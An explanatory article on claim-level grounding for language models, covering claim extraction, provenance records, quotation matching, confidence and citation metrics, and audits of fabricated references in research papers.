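# Claim-level grounding and confidence scoring against hallucination and misattribution in language models

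## What claim-level grounding is and which errors it is meant to prevent

Claim-level grounding is a way of building text-generating systems so that every factual statement a language model writes can be traced to a specific passage in a document. Language models produce text by predicting likely continuations, which can be false or cite papers that don't exist. Many systems try to prevent these errors by attaching sources to a whole answer or paragraph. Claim-level grounding instead uses a pipeline (a chain of programs and model calls) that breaks text into single factual claims, records the source of each one, scores how much trust each claim and source deserves, and lets the model write only the claims that pass.

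### How a model answers from documents

Most systems that cite sources rely on retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, a search component finds the passages in a document collection that best match it. The system puts those passages in the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a typical version in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They split Wikipedia into 100-word passages, gave ChatGPT the five best matches for each question, and allowed up to three citations for each sentence of the answer.

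Even with this arrangement, the model can add something from its training data, or join two passages into a statement that neither contains, and still put a citation at the end. When Gao and colleagues tested models on explanatory questions from a Reddit forum, about half of the best models' answers were not fully supported by the passages those answers cited.

When a citation is attached to a whole paragraph, the reader cannot tell which statements it covers. Even a sentence is often too large a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people split ChatGPT's biographies into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. The average sentence held 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. In the answers of PerplexityAI, which combines a model with a search engine, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation,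 so the presence of a citation did little to help the reader judge whether a sentence was supported.

Those figures are for systems from 2023, but coarse citations still cause trouble for readers. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how many contradictions between an answer and its sources 30 people noticed. Participants noticed 27.9% when citations pointed to whole documents, and 51.9% when each sentence of the answer linked to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it. Links to supporting sentences alone brought no gain (23.4%), which suggests that finer citations can also give readers false confidence if they show only the agreeing evidence.

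### Terms, with an example

Suppose a model has two documents, both invented here. An engineer's report contains the sentence "The Harwick bridge opened to traffic on 4 June 1932." A traffic census contains the sentence "The Elmford bridge carried 4,000 vehicles a day in 1950." The model writes:

> According to the engineer's report, the Harwick bridge opened in June 1932. It cost £40,000 to build. The traffic census shows that by 1950 it carried 4,000 vehicles a day.

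The opening date is correct and its source supports it. The cost appears in neither document, so it is unsupported, though it may be true. The traffic figure appears in the census, but for a different bridge. Someone skimming the paragraph would see two real documents named in three sentences and probably assume all of it was sourced.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One factual statement that a reader can check by itself, extracted from a longer text | The Harwick bridge opened in June 1932 |
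| Decontextualisation | Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense outside its passage | "It cost £40,000" becomes "The Harwick bridge cost £40,000 to build" |
| Source span | The exact stretch of a document from which a claim comes | The report's sentence about 4 June 1932 |
| Provenance record | Stored data tying a claim to its source: document, span, quotation, date and processing steps | An entry linking the opening date to that sentence |
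| Support (also entailment) | The relation that holds when a reader of the source text alone would accept the claim | Holds for the opening date only |
| Hallucination | A model's statement that its sources do not support, or that is false; the text specifies which | The cost (unsupported, perhaps true) |
| Misattribution | A statement credited to a source that does not exist, does not support it, or supports only part of it | The traffic figure |
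| Verifier | A model that judges whether a source supports a claim | Should reject the traffic figure |
| Confidence score | A number from 0 to 1 estimating how likely a claim is to be correct or supported | Perhaps 0.97 for the date, 0.05 for the traffic |
| Source trust score | An estimate of how often a source is right, kept apart from any single claim | One number for the whole census |
| Calibration | Agreement between scores and outcomes | Of 100 claims scored 0.9, about 90 are correct |
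| Citation precision | Roughly, the share of citations that support their statement | 1 of 2 |
| Citation recall | Roughly, the share of statements that their citations support | 1 of 3 |

Studies differ in how they compute precision and recall. In Gao and colleagues' method, a statement scores 1 on recall if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages together support it. A citation scores 1 on precision if its statement scores 1 on recall and the citation either supports the statement alone or is needed for the citations to support it together. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates citation metrics from attribution metrics, which measure whether sources support a text even when the text cites nothing.

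### Four questions to keep apart

Saying that a citation "checks out" can mean any of four things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the quoted passage occur in it?
3. Does the passage support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to look up. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of legal research reports in Chinese, describes one report that rests an argument on a "Public Data Management Regulation", an official-sounding title that the checking program could not match to any valid law or regulation. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls a citation to a nonexistent work a "ghost reference" and uses "citation unfaithfulness" for a citation to a real work that does not back the claim.

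Ordinary code can check whether a passage occurs in a document by comparing strings of text, and it does this better than a language model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that copied its quotations perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training. Its builders therefore restricted the model so that, inside a quotation, it could produce only text that appeared in the retrieved document.

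A source can support a claim to different degrees, and deciding how well it does takes judgement. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades citations on a scale that includes unrelated, peripheral (right topic, but the cited paper never discusses the point), contradicted, partially supported and accurate. Partially supported claims have some basis in the source but overreach, for instance by generalising too far. The scale treats this as a minor error, but in medicine or law the overreach may be the part that matters. In law, a real rule may also be correctly reported but not govern the case at hand, a problem that *LegalCiteTrust* counts separately as applicability.

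An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked this false answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Part of the cause is that the model must quote a source. Few pages state that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so the model may find nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Min and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only whether a chosen source supports each fact, and they make no claim about truth beyond that source.

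With a provenance record, a program can check whether the quotation occurs in the stored document. The record also shows that the pipeline had an actual document, which rules out a ghost reference among its own sources, though Tay points out that an existing paper may be retracted or the product of a paper mill. A program cannot determine from the record whether the source supports the claim or whether the claim is true. Guan (2026) makes this distinction in *Attributable by Construction*. In Guan's pipeline, every sentence links to a specific stretch of source text however badly the models perform, because the link is stored in a table. Yet the extracting model may have misread the passage, decontextualisation may have filled in the wrong name or date, the quotation may match a different occurrence of the same words, the pipeline may have merged two claims that differ slightly, and the verifier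 may be wrong. The record for the bridge's traffic figure could give the document, position and quotation correctly and still lead to a sentence about Elmford. The record does let whoever judges support read one sentence instead of a whole census.

### How often citations point to nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. For 2025, they estimate 146,932 citations to works that do not exist.

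Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of each reference in two large bibliographic databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside news stories, reports and other non-academic items and re-read garbled titles, which left 1.54% without a match. A Google Scholar search found some of those, but the remainder still includes real references that are badly formatted or come from obscure journals. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as background and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the rise was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Multiplying by the number of references gives 3,353 nonexistent citations on arXiv that month, 478 on bioRxiv, 767 on SSRN and 8,140 in PubMed Central.

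The six-digit total is less precise than it looks. The data end in August, and the figures for the last months of 2025 come from a fitted growth curve. The audit covered only a 10% sample of PubMed Central, so the PubMed Central count, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the August total, appears to be an extrapolation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title, according to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They had students look up 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives by hand, and the share of fakes in each archive agreed with the estimate within the margin of error.

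Audits of this kind are known to misread reference lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier figure of 17.0% "phantom" citations in AI survey papers because errors in extracting references from PDF files had looked like hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues subtract a baseline, which protects their results from such errors as long as the error rate stays constant. They also took about 70% of their arXiv references from authors' source files, which avoids most extraction errors.

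A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, found a far lower rate of fake references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. That is about one in 24,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated one in 370 for the same archive in August 2025. Part of the gap arises because the Columbia average includes 2023, when fakes were rare. The rest is probably due to method, since Topaz's team separated fabrications from formatting discrepancies while Zhao and colleagues counted any unexplained rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the Columbia team found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 papers in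 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both teams found that fakes are increasing, with the steepest rise starting in the middle of 2024.

Human review catches few nonexistent citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them pass arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

A title search also cannot detect when a real paper is cited for something it does not contain, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common fault. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of models on open biomedical questions, 4,649 citations were to real works and would have passed a check for existence alone. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. With a second judging model, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%.

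### From verified quotations to recorded claims

The method grew out of work on question answering. GopherCite, in 2022, answered questions from Google results and backed each answer with one word-for-word quotation. Raters judged 80% of its answers plausible and supported on a set of short factual questions, and 67% on a set of explanatory ones. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. In May 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which is the share of a text's individual facts that a chosen source supports. On biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The same month, Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that measures citation precision and recall with an automatic verifier instead of human raters. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilt the FActScore procedure with open models, and pipelines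 such as Guan's split the sources into claims instead of the model's output.

A builder can therefore apply the method at two places. Writing from recorded claims, roughly as Guan does it, runs as follows:

1. Extract claims from every source document, each with a word-for-word quotation.
2. Find each quotation in its document by text matching, store the position, and discard claims whose quotation does not turn up.
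3. Merge claims that state the same thing and flag those that conflict.
4. Select the claims that are relevant and well supported.
5. Have the model write from the selected claims only, ending each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.
6. Check each sentence against the spans behind those identifiers, and repair or drop what fails.

Checking after writing starts from the other end. Min and colleagues stop once they have the score, while a working pipeline goes on to act on it:

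1. Let the model write a draft.
2. Split the draft into claims.
3. Search the sources for passages that bear on each claim.
4. Have a verifier judge whether the passages support it.
5. Cite the passages for supported claims, and correct or delete the others.

Writing from recorded claims gives every sentence a source from the start, but the text can't include anything the extraction missed. Checking after writing works on any text, including one from another system, but it has to find evidence for statements the model may have made from memory. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions without any documents, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as those written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Their procedure only added citations and never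 removed a claim, so the result shows what happens when citations are added afterwards without verifying claims and deleting unsupported ones. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with adding or verifying citations afterwards on four datasets. They found a consistent trade-off between how much of a text has citations and how often those citations are correct, and retrieval quality mattered most for both approaches.

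## Extracting claims from text

Both ways of building the pipeline need an extractor, a program that turns source documents or a model's draft into claims. The extractor selects the sentences that state checkable facts, works out what ambiguous ones mean or leaves them out, splits what remains into single claims, and adds enough context for each claim to make sense by itself.

Min and colleagues' FActScore prompted a model to break each sentence into independent facts, without first checking whether the sentence contained any. That suits biographies, where most sentences state facts, but other text contains more advice, opinion and speculation. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators read 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers and found a factual claim in only 63% of them.

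### Claimify, stage by stage

Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, an extractor that uses a separate language-model prompt for each stage. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences with ordinary software, and shows the model each sentence along with up to five sentences before it.

In the selection stage, the model checks whether any part of the sentence can be verified against evidence. Claimify drops sentences with nothing verifiable and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about how fast a neutron star spins but keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second. It drops recommendations and general introductions to lists. It also dropped, as speculation, a sentence on how regenerative medicine "could revolutionize" transplantation.

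The next step is disambiguation, which covers two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity means that a word could refer to several things. For example, "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who, which policy or which year. Structural ambiguity means that the grammar allows two readings. The claim that AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that it advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each.

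Claimify treats a sentence as clear enough to use if a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on one reading. They would agree if the context explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but not if it only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers". When readers would not agree, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even from its clear parts. Claimify runs the selection and disambiguation prompts three times each, and a sentence goes forward only if it passes at least twice.

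This rule removes only 2.4% of sentences with DeepSeek-V3 as the model, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large, but some of them matter for attribution. One dropped sentence begins "According to CNN", praises solar power as an answer to climate change, and adds that it could dominate the US grid as early as 10 years from now. The context didn't give the current year, and it was unclear from the grammar whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's, so crediting CNN with it would have risked misattribution. But the praise was clearly CNN's, and Claimify lost that too. A developer who wants to avoid such losses could keep the clear clauses and drop only the ambiguous one.

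Claimify may extract claims that can't be checked because they lack a date. For example, it may extract "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no phrase in the sentence has two readings, although nobody can check it without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson decided against rejecting such sentences because many texts contain no dates.

In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims that each make sense on their own. It puts words it inferred from the question or context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a later checker can see which words did not come from the sentence itself.

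### One sentence, split well and badly

Suppose a newspaper article, invented here, contains these two sentences:

> Norvale Marine unveiled the N4 ferry engine in Leith. The company said on 3 May 2024 that the engine could cut fuel use by 15% and had passed its sea trials.

The second sentence reports two statements by the company. A good split repeats the speaker and the date in both claims and keeps the hedge where it belongs:

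1. Norvale Marine said on 3 May 2024 that the N4 ferry engine could cut fuel use by 15%.
2. Norvale Marine said on 3 May 2024 that the N4 ferry engine had passed its sea trials.

Here are some ways of getting it wrong:

| Extracted claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The N4 engine cuts fuel use by 15%. | It drops the speaker and the hedge, so a company's estimate becomes a fact |
| The N4 engine could cut fuel use by 15%. | It drops the speaker, so the estimate appears to be the newspaper's own |
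| Norvale Marine said that the N4 engine cuts fuel use by 15%. | It drops the hedge and so misreports the company |
| The N4 engine passed its sea trials on 3 May 2024. | It moves the date from the statement to the trials, and drops the speaker |
| The company said that the engine had passed its sea trials. | It names neither the company nor the engine, so it cannot stand alone |
| The N4 is an engine. | It is true but useless, and costs a check |
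| The whole sentence as one claim | It loses nothing, but the verifier must give one verdict on two statements |

When a model extracts a claim from text, it can easily drop the attribution. While testing their evaluation method, Metropolitansky and Larson found that a model had reduced a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed to the claim that it does. That claim is true, but the same mistake with a manufacturer's fuel figures would present as fact numbers that may be false.

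Hedged statements need an explicit rule. Anyone can check whether the company predicted that the engine will save fuel, even though the prediction itself is speculation. In Claimify's published examples, the system dropped the sentence about regenerative medicine because of its "could", but passed the CNN sentence to the next stage with its "could" intact. For a pipeline that has to report what people and organisations have said, a sensible instruction is to keep a hedged statement, including the hedge, when it has a named speaker.

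*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that addresses these losses. Before splitting the text into claims, the model lists the relations that the claims must preserve, including attribution, cause, time, comparison and negation.

### How large a claim should be

The main reason to split text into small claims is that each one gets its own verdict. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generated sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. The sentence fails as a single claim, but a pipeline that splits it can keep "mathematician" and reject "French". Small claims are also easier to judge consistently. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues,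 2026), two models graded the same items against Wikipedia. They agreed on 88.8% to 92.0% of claims, depending on which model had written the text, and on 81.5% to 85.0% of whole sentences.

However, there is no clear point at which to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This divides sensibly into one claim for each state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Every extra claim requires a search and a call to the verifier, and trivial claims raise a factuality score because they are nearly always true.

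The best claim size also depends on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. They measured several verifiers' confidence at each size as the gap between the probabilities a verifier gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts, while a smaller T5 model they had trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four facts.

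The builder can reasonably start with the smallest statement that keeps its speaker, date and degree of certainty, as in the good split of the Norvale sentence. They can then try slightly larger and smaller claims on the actual verifier, using examples with known answers.

The chosen claim size affects any score computed from the claims. Wanner and colleagues used several splitting methods to compute FActScore on the same set of biographies, in which 12 language models each described 500 people. Depending on the method, the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5.

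Most of the range in scores comes from one method, which used a grammatical analysis of each sentence and produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The methods that only prompted a language model averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The differences were sometimes larger for a single model's text. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with one prompt and 56.1% with another, and GPT-4 fell below ChatGPT with the grammatical method. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same method extracted the claims for both.

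Wanner and colleagues also found that the worked examples in a prompt mattered more than its instructions. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples scored 34.9% and 35.3% and produced nearly the same number of claims. When they wrote new examples that broke sentences into claims about a property of one thing or a relation between two, the model produced about a third more claims, and the original sentences supported 96% of them.

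They recommend comparing every claim with its source sentence and discarding those that the sentence does not support. With their own prompt, this removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims per biography. The check takes little effort and can stop a misread claim from passing through the rest of the pipeline.

### When to add the context

Splitting takes claims away from the words that explain them. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, used the same biographies to test whether a pipeline should split first or decontextualise first:

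| Order of steps | Claims that passed | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Split, then decontextualise each claim | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Decontextualise the sentence, then split | 44.6% | 40.9% |

Adding context mattered far more than whether it was done before or after splitting the text into claims. Decontextualising first can add the same background to many sentences, which produces repeated claims. A model-written biography of Dr. Dre yielded several versions of the claim that he was a rapper, and a program designed to remove duplicates failed to remove them.

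The study compares automatic scores with one another, without human verdicts, so a higher score does not prove better checking. However, the changed verdicts suggest that the added context usually helped. In a test with DnD, a prompt that splits text into claims and decontextualises them in one call, adding context changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. In nearly half of the changes to true, a name had replaced a pronoun.

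Adding context to a claim can also introduce errors. For the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the short claim "He began his wrestling career" was true. The decontextualised version added that he was also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, a different wrestler, and the verifier rejected it. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze therefore propose DnDScore, in which the verifier receives both versions but checks only the short claim, using the longer one as background. With DnDScore, the verifier accepted the claim about Guerrera.

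That result is fair for scoring a finished text. But in a pipeline that writes from its claims, the wrong alias is still in the stored version and could reach the reader. Such a pipeline should also check the words the extractor added, which is easier if the extractor marks them, as Claimify does.

### Training the splitter to suit the verifier

Since verifiers differ in the size of claim they handle best, some researchers train the splitter instead of writing a fixed prompt. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a language model should split each claim in two. They rewarded the network whenever the verifier's confidence rose after a split.

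On claims with two or four facts, the trained method raised confidence by an average of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, over four fixed prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI but showed no such gain on claims from ChatGPT. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved passages, the trained method was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the fixed prompts. The verifier became more confident without becoming more accurate, so confidence is a risky target for training.

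Magomere and colleagues trained for a broader set of goals. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate how a 405-billion-parameter version splits text into claims. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct formatting, for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for passing a quality checklist applied by another model. The table gives averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported items.

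| Splitter | Macro-F1 | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| Lu and colleagues' trained policy, 70B model | 65.9 | 1.7 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, 8B model without training | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| The same prompt, 405B model | 71.1 | 8.7 |
| The same prompt, 8B model after training | 71.8 | 8.1 |

The trained model matches one about fifty times its size, which makes extraction much cheaper. Its accuracy gains are narrower than the average suggests. The reinforcement learning used biographies, and so did four of the six tests. On the other two, which used world-knowledge questions and Copilot answers, the trained model scored slightly below the same model with only the prompt (67.2 against 68.6, and 59.2 against 60.0). For contracts or medical papers, a good prompt may work as well as this training.

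The experiments also show why a splitter should not learn from the verifier alone. When Magomere and colleagues removed the checklist and the imitation stage, the model learned to make fewer, larger claims. It scored 72.7 on one set of biographies, close to the fully trained model's 73.2, but only 64.9 on the world-knowledge questions, below the untrained model's 68.6. Large claims tend to hide errors. With the policy from Lu and colleagues, the verifier recognised 93.7% of the supported Copilot answers but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones.

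### Measuring an extractor

A builder can test an extractor on sample passages by measuring the claims' faithfulness, coverage, and size, and checking whether each claim makes sense on its own.

Faithfulness is the share of extracted claims that follow from the passage. A language model can judge whether a claim follows if it is given the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, and a language model using their prompt gave a different label for five. An older model trained specifically to recognise entailment differed from the hand labels on 12 claims when given the context and on 32 when given only the sentence.

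To measure coverage, the tester lists the pieces of information in each sentence, marks which are checkable, and looks for each one in the extracted claims. For example, a sentence might describe the iconic American flag as having 50 stars and 13 stripes. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" misses both checkable pieces and includes one that can't be checked. It would still get a perfect score on a cruder test that only measures whether the extractor found something in the sentence.

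It is hard to tell whether a claim stands alone just by reading it. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete. But if Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a search might turn up Smith's opposition to AI regulation and lead the verifier to reject the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both the original and the rewrite, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the original was missing context that affected the result.

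They also look for claims that could be verified with the wrong evidence. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy, might be supported by a page about a building architect named John Miller. A pipeline that cited that page would attribute a true claim to the wrong source. About 7% to 8% of Claimify's claims had this fault, depending on the search engine.

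To check the size of claims, the tester can count claims per sentence and look for repetition. In a blind reading of claims from 25 responses, Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt covered the content well but almost always produced overlapping claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier extractors, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 Copilot answers, using GPT-4o for all four. VeriScore selects, splits and decontextualises in one prompt, while SAFE extends FActScore's prompt and decontextualises separately. The coverage score gives equal credit for including checkable information and for leaving out uncheckable information.

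| Extractor | Faithful | Coverage score | Stands alone | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 83.7 | 80.5% | 3.3 |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 62.5 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 57.3 | 78.7% | 3.8 |
| DnD | 89.1% | 56.2 | 78.6% | 4.6 |

Claimify's clearest advantage is in coverage. It captured 87.6% of the checkable pieces, while VeriScore captured 56.1%. SAFE and DnD captured about as many as Claimify or more, but they also captured most of the uncheckable material. Much of Claimify's advantage comes from its selection stage, without which its coverage score fell to 54.4. Removing disambiguation lowered the coverage score to 75.9 and faithfulness to 98.3%.

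However, Claimify's lead over VeriScore in coverage shrank to 0.1 points when Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o. The coverage test also excluded sentences that Claimify had skipped as ambiguous, so the score does not reflect any claims lost by skipping them. The study did not test extraction from source documents, which a pipeline that writes from recorded claims needs.

Bouchard and colleagues published a manual check of another extractor in February 2026. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 model responses and judged 409 (99.8%) faithful to the response. Thirteen (3.2%) were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the extractor had left out three claims. With one error in 410, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, or 1,400 wrong claims in a store of 100,000. The uncertainty is probably greater than that,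 because the claims came from only 15 responses.

The 99.8% measures agreement with what a model wrote, which may itself be false. Bouchard and colleagues had a model grade the claims from five language models against Wikipedia, and it marked only 65% to 79% of them correct, depending on which model wrote them and on the topic. The extractor had reproduced the models' errors along with their facts. A pipeline that checks text after writing it needs this, because the verifier can catch an invented date only if the extractor passes it on unchanged. In a pipeline that writes from recorded claims, the extractor takes claims from the sources themselves, so a faithful claim matches its source, though the source may be wrong.

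## Recording where each claim comes from

An extracted claim is stored in a database as a sentence without its surrounding text. Its provenance record lets a person or program find the original words, repeat a check, or trace a mistake to the step that caused it.

### What the record holds

The table shows a record for one claim about the fictional Norvale ferry engine, assuming the newspaper article contains only the two sentences in the earlier example.

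| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | Norvale Marine said on 3 May 2024 that the N4 ferry engine had passed its sea trials. | The statement that later steps check, merge and write from |
| Quotation | "The company said on 3 May 2024 that the engine could cut fuel use by 15% and had passed its sea trials." | The words a reader compares with the claim |
| Position | Characters 54 to 157 | Opens the document at the right place |
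| Context | Characters 0 to 53 | Shows where the extractor found "Norvale Marine" and "N4 ferry" |
| Document | Identifier, title and web address | Identifies the source in a citation |
| Document version | Published 4 May 2024, retrieved 2 June 2026, no corrections | Shows which text the extractor read |
| Extraction | Model, prompt, settings and date of the run | Lets a developer find and redo every claim from a faulty run |
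| Relation | Copied wording | Separates copied statements from summaries and inferences |
| Equivalent claims | Cluster 12 | Links to other documents that state the same thing |
| Status | Quotation found, support not yet checked | Keeps unchecked claims out of the finished text |

Storing the quotation along with its position helps a program find the passage again after the article changes. If an editor adds one word at the top, every later character shifts and the stored positions point to the wrong text. The program can then search the new version for the quotation, or detect that it has been removed. Guan published about 320,000 claim records from news articles with positions but no quotations, because the articles belong to their publishers. A script fills in the quotations from the user's own copy, which has to match the one Guan used.

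*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a review, recommends recording the source version and the extraction version separately, since either can change without the other. A journal may retract an article that the pipeline read correctly, or a developer may change the prompt and get different claims from the same article. Character positions are of little use in tables and figures, so the review also recommends recording row, column and header coordinates for tables, and panel and image-region coordinates for figures. PROV-O, a standard for describing provenance, provides a shared vocabulary for documents, processing steps, and the people or programs that carried them out.

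*TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) shows why the status field matters. It describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments at a US government laboratory. The assistant's records list missing fields and the reason for any failed automatic check, such as an unsupported unit. Links between records are marked "proposed" until a reviewer accepts or rejects them, and the system stores who reviewed each link and when. Searches rank accepted links first, then proposed ones, then rejected ones. In a small pilot, human reviewers marked only 11 of 43 extracted facts as correct, so a database without a status field would have mixed a few good facts with many bad ones.

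### Copying a quotation and then finding it

Language models often miscount when someone asks them for the position of a passage. Guan's pipeline, called CAMS, avoids the problem by having the model copy words and leaving the search to ordinary code:

1. The pipeline splits long documents into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The model returns each claim with a quotation copied from the document and the document's identifier. The prompt forbids it to report positions.
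3. The code searches the document for the exact quotation.
4. If that fails, the code simplifies both texts to remove differences in case, spacing and punctuation. It then compares the quotation with successive stretches of the document and accepts the most similar one if it scores at least 0.85.
5. The code converts the match back to a position in the original document and stores it.
6. If nothing reaches 0.85, the pipeline drops the claim.

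On a sample of news articles, exact search found 88% of quotations and approximate search found another 9%. The pipeline dropped the remaining 3%. When Guan used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that copies less reliably, the share of quotations matched fell from 97% to about 90%.

The approximate search uses a score based on how many characters a program would have to insert or delete to turn one string into the other:

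similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of both strings)

Suppose the document says "The Harwick bridge opened to traffic on 4 June 1932", which has 51 characters, and the model copies the year as 1923. One deletion and one insertion repair the mistake, so the similarity is 1 − 2/102, or 0.98. The quotation would pass a threshold of 0.85 despite the wrong year, and could pass with as many as seven of the 51 characters wrong.

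Approximate matching is useful for handling curly quotation marks and stray line breaks, but it should not accept a changed number or a missing "not", so a builder can require digits and negations to match exactly. Storing the document's text at the matched position is also safer than storing the model's copy, although the claim itself may still contain a wrong year.

For 4% of quotations in Guan's sample, the code found the same words in the wrong place. A longer quotation makes this less likely.

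Many recent models copy text accurately without special training. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% of its quotations exactly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all of them exactly. Some smaller models did much worse, with GPT-4.1 mini at 55.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 44.8%. The search step is therefore still useful, particularly when a builder uses a cheap model for extraction.

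### Why every sentence leads to real text

CAMS groups equivalent claims into clusters and gives each cluster an identifier, such as g4. A stored table lists the document positions for each identifier. Since the pipeline has already dropped every claim whose quotation it couldn't find, each identifier leads to at least one real passage in a document. The writing model must end every sentence with identifiers, and the pipeline drops any sentence whose identifiers it can't parse. The link from sentence to source therefore holds even with weak models. Guan points out that any pipeline can easily provide this guarantee by requiring identifiers and storing the table.

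The guarantee does not ensure that the source supports the claim, because a model still determines what the claim says and which identifier to attach to a sentence. Jacobson and colleagues distinguish quotations found in the cited chunk, quotations found elsewhere in the paper, approximate matches, and quotations they could not locate. They warn that even when a quotation is found in the cited chunk, the extractor may have assigned it to the wrong material or the wrong field of the record.

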